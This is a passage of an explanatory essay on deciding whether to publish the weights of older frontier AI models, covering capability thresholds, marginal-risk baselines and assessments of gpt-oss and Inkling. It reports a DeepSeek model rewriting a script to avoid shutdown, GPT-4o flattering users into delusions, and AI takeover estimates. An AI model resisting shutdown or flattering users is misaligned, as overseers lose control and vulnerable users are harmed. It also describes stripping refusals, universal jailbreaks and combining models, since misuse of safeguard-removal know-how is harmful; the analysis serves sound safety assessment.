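They propose setting the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, some way before a "severe" one. By "substantial" they mean more than detectable, because a large enough study can detect an effect too small to matter. They don't want developers to avoid sensitive tests for fear of finding something, so a small uplift should prompt further investigation and work on safeguards but not count as intolerable.

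They also describe two ways to handle statistical uncertainty. A developer can check whether the average measured uplift is below the threshold or, more strictly, whether the top of the confidence interval is. If the threshold is 10 points and a small trial finds an uplift of 6, with an interval from 1 to 11, the model passes the first check but fails the stricter one. The researchers would then want a larger trial to narrow the interval.

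For some thresholds, they propose that developers ignore a model's built-in refusals, because users can bypass or remove them. Testers should use a version that needs no jailbreaking and add the tools and further training that a determined user could be expected to add. These additions matter most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

### Leaving room for later improvement

Users can fine-tune an old model, give it better tools, let it work longer on each problem or combine it with other models. The Berkeley researchers cite a study in which a group of open models working together outperformed single fine-tuned ones on various tasks. A test on release day captures little of the improvement these methods can bring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, therefore treats a one-time test as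 a lower bound on what a model may be able to do. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the developer put into assessing its risk.

The developer therefore needs a safety margin. If M is the measured capability, e is what the testers missed, g is what users will add later and H is the threshold, a model is safe to publish only if

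M + e + g ≤ H, or equivalently M ≤ H − (e + g).

The margin is e + g. For a closed model, g only has to cover the time until the next test, because the developer can then retest the model and change its safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends re-testing whenever a model's tools or training change substantially. Once the weights are public, users make those changes and the developer may never hear of them, so g has to cover the whole time anyone might use the model.

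A model's capabilities are somewhat easier to assess once it has been in use for a while. After a year of selling access, the developer has seen how people use the model and has had time to find abilities that the first tests missed. Some of the improvement in the tools used with the model has also already happened, so its effect can be measured. The developer gets this advantage only if it tests the model again with current tools, because the safety report from launch leaves out a year of progress in everything used with the model.

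How large the margin should be is harder to say. Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold halfway to human expert level for models intended for open release. They offer this as an example of prudence and do not base it on an estimate of how much fine-tuning can improve a model's performance.

### Judgement and proxies

Fixed thresholds are less exact than they look. OpenAI says its pre-release evaluations measure proxies, and it calls its final decision a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and points out that a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work.

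A model's score on a biology test can be a poor measure of how much it would help someone make a biological weapon, because answering a virologist's questions is only part of making one. By May 2025, several leading models had outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A threshold set halfway to expert level on that test would have ruled out releasing any of them openly. Yet the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who cites these results in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, put the chance that OpenAI's o3 could give amateurs substantial help with biological weapons at only about 35%, even with testers getting the best out of it.

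Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May, calling the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. A model that gave such a team a great deal of help but couldn't replace its best scientist might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

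Defenders of thresholds can reply that uncertainty should count against release. OpenAI took a similarly cautious approach with Astra, tightening security and pausing some internal work more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. Third parties could also set the thresholds instead of developers, and Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts thought they should. The relative test also requires judgement, since an evaluator has to choose the benchmark, the rival models and what counts as a match.

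The reply is sound, but caution has a greater downside when the decision is whether to release weights. A company that wrongly treats a closed model as dangerous has to add safeguards but can still sell access, while one that wrongly treats an old model as too dangerous to publish gives up all the benefits of open release. The Berkeley researchers accept this downside and ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

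### When defences change

A capability threshold set in 2025 reflects the defences that existed then. If firms that make DNA to order learn to recognise dangerous requests, for example, the same capability does less damage. A model could then be above the capability threshold but below any sensible risk threshold, and keeping it closed would not protect anyone.

Raman and colleagues partly allow for this. They would set a firm line earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences are usually harder, slower and more expensive to build than software patches. They think a more adaptive approach may make sense for cyberattacks.

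A developer can revise a fixed threshold without raising it every time newer models become more capable. Evidence that defenders can now stop an attack is a reason to raise the threshold, because the expected harm has fallen. The release of another dangerous model does not show that defenders can stop an attack, and may mean that the expected harm has risen. A developer can therefore keep the 2021 baseline for measuring uplift and separately reconsider how much uplift to tolerate.

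Defences can also fall behind. Greenblatt expects the biological risk from a given model to grow over time as scientists design more dangerous viruses and the knowledge becomes public. A developer that learns its threshold was too high can lower it for the next model but cannot recall weights it has already published, which is another reason for a wide margin.

### When the benefits may be greater

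The Berkeley researchers hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but would let regulators weigh risks and benefits below that level. By contrast, Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model's weights even after the model passes a critical level, if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

Greenblatt makes a much more detailed case that crossing a threshold does not settle whether to release a model openly. He wrote soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. He estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that making models with that ability openly available would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping all such models closed behind good safeguards.

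Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. Those inputs give

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year,

or a little more, which is well short of 100,000. Reaching his figure takes an added chance of about 0.33% a year, or an average toll of about 100 million. He does stress that a few pandemics could be far worse than the rest and that one attack could inspire others, which may account for the difference. One reader, working from the average toll of epidemics since 1900, put expected deaths at about 2.4 million a year in any case, so that 100,000 would be an increase of roughly 4%. The reader did not know whether that was too high or too low.

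Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, because open models would have to add about 0.1% to 1% more to economic output than the same models would if kept closed. On this comparison alone, he would consider release harmful.

A larger danger changes his conclusion. He gives roughly a 30% chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights could reduce that danger by helping safety research outside the companies and by showing the public what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from open release.

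Twenty percent of about 8.2 billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open availability would offset 100,000 deaths if it lowered that toll by just one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction, since open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable. An equally small increase in the toll would double the expected deaths from 100,000 to 200,000.

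He is also much more cautious about acting on the argument than its conclusion might suggest. He calls such a release a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body approves it, and he declines to campaign for or against it. He would want developers at least to remove virology material from the training data and push for better screening of DNA orders. He guesses that removing the virology material could cut the risk by a factor of two or three. The case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

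Greenblatt also has absolute thresholds, but he sets them higher. He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or survive and copy themselves without human help. He thinks the same is probably true once they can significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons. He and the Berkeley researchers therefore disagree partly about where the line belongs. They also disagree about whether a developer may accept a large number of expected deaths now to reduce the chance of catastrophe later, which better capability tests would not settle.

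Both the benefits and the harms in his calculation would be different for an older model. Safety researchers learn less from a model that no longer resembles the most advanced systems, and the public has already seen better ones. His estimate of deaths is also for the change from no open models of this kind to some. If several are already public, one more release would add only part of that harm and benefit.

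## What to compare with: the best open model or a safeguarded API

By the time a developer considers openly releasing an old model, people can usually already download some capable models and pay for access to better ones. The developer's estimate of how much harm the release would add depends on which of these it compares the old model with. If it chooses a closed model, the estimate also depends on whether it considers everything that model can do or only what the safeguards allow.

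### Two definitions from 2024

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) calls marginal risk a central concept in many risk analyses. It credits the concept to Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote Stanford HAI's 2024 paper on open models. They defined marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search.

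Kapoor and colleagues let the assessor choose the baseline, including a hypothetical one such as releasing the model only through an API. An assessor who chooses the API must examine how well its defences work rather than assume that a closed model is safe. They also ask assessors to specify the misuser and their resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different alternatives. When they applied the framework to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these six studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

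NTIA used a narrower definition in its report of the same year. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met all of these conditions:

- It is greater for models with open weights than for such models without them.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion weights.
- It comes from models whose weights will become public in future, over and above those already public.

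A risk therefore has to exceed every baseline on the list, so in effect only the smallest difference counts. If a release adds a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with the open models already in circulation, it counts as adding almost none. NTIA chose this approach because it didn't want the government to restrict open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

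NTIA could not quantify marginal risk. Its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* describes measuring this risk as "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly how well future models would perform. NTIA (2024) recommended that the US government watch for risks but not restrict the open models then available. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model may arrive only once its weights are public, because researchers mostly study models after release.

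The developer of an older closed model has its weights, so it can modify the model as an attacker would and compare the result with current open models before deciding whether to release the weights. Outsiders can't do this and have to rely on what the developer tells them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company sells access to a newer flagship model and is considering publishing the weights of an older one. With those weights, a misuser who makes 100 attempts at some harmful task would succeed 30 times. The table shows how often the misuser would succeed by other means, and how much the older model's weights appear to add.

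| What the misuser uses instead | Successes in 100 attempts | Apparent effect of the release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | +25 |
| Best open model | 20 | +10 |
| Flagship behind its API | 8 | +22 |
| Flagship without safeguards | 60 | −30 |

All four subtractions are correct. The company could truthfully say that the older model is only half as effective as its flagship, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that the older model is six times as effective as having no AI.

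But the −30 cannot be an effect of the release. Publishing the weights gives the misuser a new option and takes none away, so it can't make them less likely to succeed. The figure is negative because it compares the released model with the flagship without its safeguards, which the misuser never had. With the safeguards in place, the misuser gets 8 successes from the flagship, not 60.

To find what the release changes, the company has to ask what the misuser would have done without it. A misuser who wants to succeed will choose the best option within reach. If b is the success rate with that option and r is the success rate with the newly published weights, the release adds

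max(0, r − b).

Here the misuser can use the tools available without AI (5 successes in every 100 attempts), the best open model (20) or the flagship's API (8). The open model is the best of these, so b is 20 and the release adds 10 successes in every 100 attempts.

A safeguarded API can still be the baseline if it helps a misuser more than the best open model does. If the best open model produced only 6 successes, the misuser's best option would be the flagship's API, with 8, and the release would add 22. If the flagship's safeguards let through half of its 60 successes, the API would provide 30, and releasing the older weights would add nothing.

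As that last case shows, a company with leaky safeguards can report a lower marginal risk for publishing its old model than a company with good safeguards can. But if the company published the model and then repaired its safeguards, bringing the API back down to 8, misusers would still have the weights. They would succeed 10 more times in 100 than if the company had made the repair and published nothing.

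### What is within reach

The answer also depends on the misuser. Suppose the best open model needs a rack of expensive hardware and the older model runs on a single graphics processor. Without the release, someone who can't get the rack can use only the API, so the release adds 22 for that person. It adds 10 for someone who can get the rack. If half of all misusers are in each position, the average is 16.

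Hardware needs vary widely among open models. xAI's Grok 2 comes as about 500 GB of files. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on one 80 GB processor and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. Renting computers or paying another company to host an open model narrows the difference, but both cost money and may leave a record.

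Zhang proposes describing misusers by six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Fixing these in advance lets an assessor say which alternatives the misuser has, and makes it harder to choose the baseline after seeing the results.

Counting successes per attempt also understates what a misuser gains from having the weights, because nobody can stop that person from trying again. If each attempt in the example were independent, five attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

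1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

using the older model's weights, and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% using the best open model. If the company running the API closed the account after two attempts, the figure there would be 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%. The release now adds 16 points compared with the open model and 68 compared with the API, up from 10 and 22. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails once will often fail again in the same way, so these figures are too high. But the direction is right wherever failure costs the misuser little.

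Wallace and colleagues faced the same issue when they tested gpt-oss on professional-level hacking exercises. They estimated that the model would solve three quarters of them with 367 attempts at each. They thought a well-funded group working in private, for example searching published code for flaws, might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

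### Choosing a baseline

It is fair to compare an older model with the best open one because users can run either model privately, remove its refusals and keep it for good. An evaluator can run the same tests on both without guessing how well a company's filters work. Where the best open model is the misuser's best option, as in the example, this comparison gives the right answer.

If developers compare their models with the best open model, the least cautious capable developer sets the standard for everyone. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, and The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for it. A company that compares its own model with GLM-5.2 may test very carefully, but Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.2 has largely determined how dangerous the company's model is allowed to be.

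The argument for comparing open weights with a safeguarded API is that a company that doesn't publish its old model will normally keep selling access to it, or to a successor on similar terms. This comparison shows how much protection the company gives up by publishing.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks and tracks which biology requests different models refuse, has found a weakness in the safeguarded-API baseline. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that a handful of highly capable closed models have the strongest guardrails, but that these guardrails offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable model that seldom refuses. In the worked example, the API comparison gives 22 when the true effect is 10, because the misuser would have used the open model instead of the API.

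Assessors also have trouble establishing what an API lets through. SecureBio's scores for the same model change from one day to the next, and it takes this as evidence that companies keep adjusting their safeguards. An assessor who tests the API while its safeguards are weak will therefore find that releasing the weights adds less than it would after the safeguards are tightened.

Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. The most permissive combination refused 1% of the hazardous tasks, and the strictest refused 62%. Many combinations refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Someone who gets an answer may still fail in the laboratory, so these rates don't show how often misuse would succeed, but they are a good reason to follow Kapoor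 and colleagues' advice and measure an API's safeguards before relying on them. Most refusals came from filters on the provider's servers that acted before the model began to reason about the task, and those filters aren't included when someone downloads the weights.

People who argue that an old model is safe because it trails the frontier often compare it with the flagship at full strength, which is a poor baseline. It makes a company's old model appear safer whenever its secret model improves, even though nothing has changed for anyone outside the company. The flagship's full ability is still relevant as an upper limit on what misusers could get from it, since some skilled ones do get past safeguards or divide a harmful project into requests that look innocent. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request,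 in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The baseline without AI has the opposite fault, because comparing a release with it attributes to that release a lot of harm that misusers could already do with other open models. It does suit the thresholds in "Fixed capability thresholds", because newer models can't shift it.

None of these comparisons is right in every case, because the best option available to a misuser can change. Instead of choosing one in advance, an assessor can report the result for each option and then say which one a given misuser would use. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's new policy requires it to compare each model with both the strongest open model and the leading closed models available through APIs. DeepSeek uses the closed models to make review stricter, so a model that matches them needs more justification for release, but a model isn't cleared just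 because it trails them.

### The same model as a service and as weights

Evaluators can measure how much the protections on a developer's servers contribute to safety by testing one model with and without them. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested DeepSeek's model on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Without guardrails, the model broke safety rules much more often than through a guarded API. When testers tried to get round its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the field. Adding guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

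DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and agreed the fee in advance, but had no say over the tests or the findings. Concordia AI worked entirely through an API, without access to the model's internals, so the results without guardrails describe the model as DeepSeek trained it, not a version that someone had retrained to be more harmful. The real difference between the service and the weights is probably larger than the evaluation measured.

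Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open models in all five fields. A misuser who wants the most effective tool could use a stronger open model instead, so for that person the missing guardrails matter less than one would think from the scores.

The reasoning doesn't extend to accidents. In loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% figure needs some caution because the model often appeared to recognise that it was in a test. An ordinary user who runs into this behaviour hasn't sought out the most dangerous model available. The harm depends on how many people run the model and what they let it do, so a more capable open model doesn't cancel it. For such risks, a developer should compare the weights with its own guarded service even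 if better open models exist.

SaferAI compared two models of roughly similar ability, and its Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses), according to The Next Web. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests.

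SaferAI's result makes the API comparison look very favourable to closed models. If Opus 4.7 refuses nearly every harmful hacking request, a misuser gets little from it for that purpose, however capable it is. An older model nearly as capable as Opus 4.7 could then add a great deal when published, despite being behind the frontier. Once GLM-5.2 was free to download, though, misusers had a capable model that refused nothing, and the same release would have added much less. Opus 4.7's refusals did not change in either case. ("Delay as time to prepare defences" covers Anthropic's findings on the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.)

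### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked the absolute question of whether an attacker could train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, up to the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity. It also asked the relative question of whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both.

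Wallace and colleagues tried to find the worst that an attacker could do with the model. They assumed the attacker was a technically skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, good training infrastructure and specialist data, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to produce a version that almost never refused, then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in each field. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

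One test shows why OpenAI didn't assess only the version it planned to publish. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, that version scored about 0% because it declined to answer. After the extra training, the model scored above the experts' mark of roughly 20%. A developer that reported only the first result would have measured the model's willingness to answer rather than its ability.

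To answer the absolute question, the researchers compared the modified model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. It did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, which covers a slightly different version, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge as well. On four outside tests by SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

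The modified model was also still weak at some of the skills that matter most in a laboratory. OpenAI had biologists write up 52 procedures they had used themselves that could not be found online, then introduce mistakes for the models to diagnose. No model reached 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

In cybersecurity, the extra training helped little. The modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking exercises, and neither model could complete an attack unaided in any of five simulated networks. The researchers attributed this mostly to general failings, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on promising approaches, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

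For biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what a misuser might get from o3 by evading its safeguards. This version corresponds to the flagship without safeguards in the worked example. Scoring below it is good evidence that gpt-oss was below High, because o3 was, but it does not show that gpt-oss added nothing to what misusers could get from o3's API. The difference between o3 with and without refusals hardly affected the cybersecurity tests, because the public version refused only 0.7% of the time.

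To answer the relative question, OpenAI first compared the modified gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, the strongest open model available for the purpose. On SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access. During the assessment, two other Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. Its own tests then showed that these models were strong enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

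The modified gpt-oss was still generally the strongest open model in biology, though not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than R1-0528 at finding errors in published laboratory procedures, and within the margin of error of all three rivals on the long written questions. It was clearly better than all three at diagnosing mistakes in the biologists' unpublished procedures.

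OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training, and it tested most of them without web access. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which is the safer error for a release decision. If a developer instead gave the extra training and web access only to rival models, it could understate how much its own model added, so a reassuring result would be very weak evidence that release was safe.

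Outsiders also checked the method. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It replaced an outdated virology test and added a test of laboratory skills whose answers the model could not have seen in training.

Wallace and colleagues emphasized the relative comparison more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing a model's weights. That could also be a reason to emphasize the absolute test, since the comparison with other open models describes the situation on release day and the weights stay available long after it.

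### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company reasons that because the models were not the most capable at the frontier, it mainly had to determine whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

The company ran its own evaluations of the models, covering weapons and hacking skills, harmful requests in general, and harmful prompts in 17 languages using text, images and sound. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to draw out their worst-case capabilities.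 It found its internal results in line with those of other open models and concluded that release was not likely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote that finding no advance in dangerous capability was "important but not sufficient". A model can score no higher than its rivals on any test and still be easier to misuse, because it is simpler to adapt, runs on cheaper machines or accepts photographs and speech as well as text. Someone struggling with an experiment might find it much easier to show the model a picture than to describe the problem. The company considered whether any of these features made harmful capability meaningfully easier to use.

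Wallace and colleagues listed as a limitation of their study that they treated test scores as the only determinant of marginal risk, when ease of fine-tuning or running the model might matter as well. In terms of the worked example, a test score indicates how often a misuser succeeds with a model, but these other features determine how many misusers can use it at all. An older flagship is often large and hard to run, which counts in favour of publishing it, at least until somebody makes a smaller version.

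### A moving target

Both companies compared their models with open models that other developers had already released, and that standard rose a great deal between the two decisions. In August 2025, the open models OpenAI could compare against included R1-0528 and Kimi K2. By July 2026, they also included GLM-5.2, which CAISI found about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, OpenAI's December 2025 model. A developer whose test was whether its model was more dangerous than existing open models could therefore have released a much more capable model in 2026 than in 2025.

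The gpt-oss assessment shows the same effect within a single decision. If OpenAI had finished before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, it could have compared gpt-oss only with R1-0528, and might have had to report that gpt-oss advanced open models' biological capabilities by a few points. The later comparison was more favourable because two competitors had released new models. A developer whose model fails the relative test can wait for a rival's release and repeat the test without changing the model.

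Critics of marginal risk also doubt that companies make the same comparison. Zhang, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, warns that these comparisons can mislead because they need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. Two companies could assess equally dangerous models in the same month and reach different conclusions because only one of them tested rival models with web access and extra training.

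Supporters can answer that the baseline should move when misusers get a better open model, because publishing an older one then changes less. An assessor who kept using last year's baseline would overestimate the effect of the release. This is correct for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach High or Critical levels without any one of them making a clear jump.

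A developer can at least let others check the comparison by naming the rival models and the date, testing those models as thoroughly as its own, and publishing each baseline's score next to the difference. Readers of the worked example would then see both that the older model succeeds 30 times in 100 and that it adds 10 to the baseline. If next year's best open model succeeded 28 times, the same release would add only 2, but readers could still judge the older model's success rate of 30 in 100.

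## When a capability is already available, does another release add harm?

In the worked example, publishing an older model added nothing if misusers already had something better. The third premise of the relative argument, that re-releasing what is already available adds no meaningful harm, extends this to harm in general. But the example's result depends on misusers knowing their options and picking the best one, and the calculation leaves out unintended harm.

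### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues consider a company that wants to weaken its model's safeguards to match those of an equally capable competitor. They argue that total misuse stays the same only if misusers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They question whether misusers would know of the other model or could always switch easily, and think it unlikely that they would gain nothing from a second model. The same conditions apply to an older flagship, because publishing its weights removes every safeguard that runs on the developer's servers.

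Developers and testing bodies follow new releases closely, but someone planning an attack may have heard only of the famous models and settle for a less capable one. An older flagship may well be that famous, less capable model. In the earlier example, 100 attempts succeeded 20 times with the best open model and 8 times with the company's API. Suppose now that the older model's weights would give only 16 successes. The release adds nothing for a misuser who knows about the open model, but it adds 8 for one who would otherwise have tried the API. If 30% of misusers are in the latter position, the average increase is

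0.3 × (16 − 8) = 2.4

successes per 100 attempts, although a better model was public all along. (A famous name could also draw some misusers away from the better model, which would lower the figure.)

People don't always run the models that score best. *Silent Brothers*, a security study by SentinelLABS, found about 175,000 publicly accessible computers running open models through a program called Ollama during 293 days of internet scans. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families however the researchers counted, although Alibaba and Google had released successors to Qwen2 and Gemma2 before the scans ended. At least 201 of the computers used a standard prompt intended to remove safety rules. Most of the owners were presumably ordinary users, so the study is only indirect evidence of what misusers would choose.

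Williams and colleagues think switching between models is usually easy, but that moving from a closed model to an open one could be an exception because it requires hardware and software. People who already use an older flagship through its API have working prompts, familiar documentation and software built around the model, and could keep them all if the developer published the weights.

Running costs often limit the harm that releasing an older flagship adds, because flagships tend to be large. On the machines that SentinelLABS found, the most common models had 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the versions stored each weight in about four bits. Storing weights that way would shrink a 500 GB model at 16 bits per weight to about 125 GB, which is still far too large for most home computers. An older flagship that was cheap to run, or that a hosting company offered cheaply, would reach many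 more people.

The condition about using two models together fails if each model is good at something the other is not. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can combine models to do harm that neither would enable alone. An older flagship model with an unusual skill could therefore be useful to someone who already has a better general model.

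### Why equal scores don't make two models interchangeable

Suppose two models each solve 60 tasks out of 100. If they solve the same 60, the second adds nothing. If their failures are independent, someone who tries both will fail at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the tasks and succeed at 84%. More generally, if r is the correlation between their failures, both models fail on a share of tasks equal to

0.4² + r × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.24r.

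*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If failures at harmful tasks were as strongly correlated, the second model would add about 5 or 6 successes in 100, not 24. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a question from one multiple-choice leaderboard, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors.

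Leading models therefore seem to overlap a lot, but not completely. Neither study tested hacking or laboratory skills, where the overlap could differ. A second model helps only if the user can tell when the first has failed, which is easier with code than with a month-long experiment.

Models with the same average score can also differ by subject, language or type of input. A benchmark of English text doesn't measure how well an older flagship works in Swahili or interprets a photograph. The ranking of gpt-oss against its rivals, for example, changed from test to test. Wallace and colleagues also noted that test scores might not reflect differences in how often models make things up. Those differences would matter more to a novice who can't spot a false instruction than to an expert.

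Ease of fine-tuning can matter as much as quality, as image generators show. Stable Diffusion had been open since 2022, and people were already fine-tuning it to make deepfakes, realistic fake images of identifiable people, when Black Forest Labs released a rival, Flux, in August 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that uploads of deepfake models to Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, jumped that month. In the paper's sample, 29% of Flux variants were for making deepfakes, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. Within about half a year, people had downloaded Flux's deepfake variants from Civitai about 722,000 times, almost as often as Stable Diffusion's (759,000), which had been available for much longer. Across both families, 96% of the deepfake variants targeted women.

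Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rapid rise in deepfake models mainly to cheap fine-tuning, which takes a few dozen pictures and a consumer-grade computer. Flux also produced better images than earlier open models, so its release doesn't show what would happen with a weaker one. But its release still appears to have added a lot of harm, even though people could already make deepfakes with an open model. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 also remained popular, with over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, nearly three times as many as the main version of Flux.

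One more release probably matters least to a determined expert, who can compare several open models, rent hardware for the strongest and fine-tune it. The attackers Wallace and colleagues imagined, who had millions of dollars to spend on computing, could have retrained Kimi K2 instead of gpt-oss. A weaker model would help them only if it had a skill that the best one lacked. The release matters more to people who would not have found, run or adapted the better model. They are less likely to manage a complex attack, but they could still make a deepfake, which takes little skill.

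### Accidents and vulnerable users

Someone who wants to misuse a model may need only one good one, so a better model can make a weaker one redundant. Accidents are different, because the weaker model can still harm its own users. Williams and colleagues expect harms such as bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and worsening delusions to increase with the number of people exposed, even if an equally risky model is already available.

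The increase depends on how many people start using the model and what they would have used otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people take up a newly published model that seriously harms 5 in every 100,000 users a year. If 600,000 of them would have used an equally risky open model, their risk stays the same. If the other 400,000 would have used a safeguarded service that harms 1 in 100,000, the release adds

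400,000 × (5 − 1) ÷ 100,000 = 16

serious harms a year. The model's rank on capability tests doesn't enter the calculation. If most users came from a riskier model, the release would reduce the number of accidents.

The dangers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older flagship launched in May 2024, had little to do with how it ranked against other models. It tended to mirror and encourage its users, and some came to see it as a friend or therapist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, doctors linked it to psychotic delusions, and a victim-support group collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. In February 2026, a California judge decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing by ChatGPT users. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and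 Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company faced more than 50 consumer-harm lawsuits by September, although 30 of these were new suits over a single school shooting.

These counts don't give a rate of harm, because GPT-4o had a huge number of users. Some of them credit it with keeping them alive, including a man who told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. But even a small difference in how a model responds can affect many people. Tom's Guide reported in October 2025 that more than a million people a week expressed suicidal intent while using ChatGPT. If a model responded worse than its replacement to one in a thousand of them, that would affect about 1,000 people a week.

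In late January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder points out that this could be hundreds of thousands of people. The petition *Save GPT-4o* disputes the figure, arguing that ChatGPT had been automatically switching users to newer models, and asks OpenAI to publish the weights as a "legacy model".

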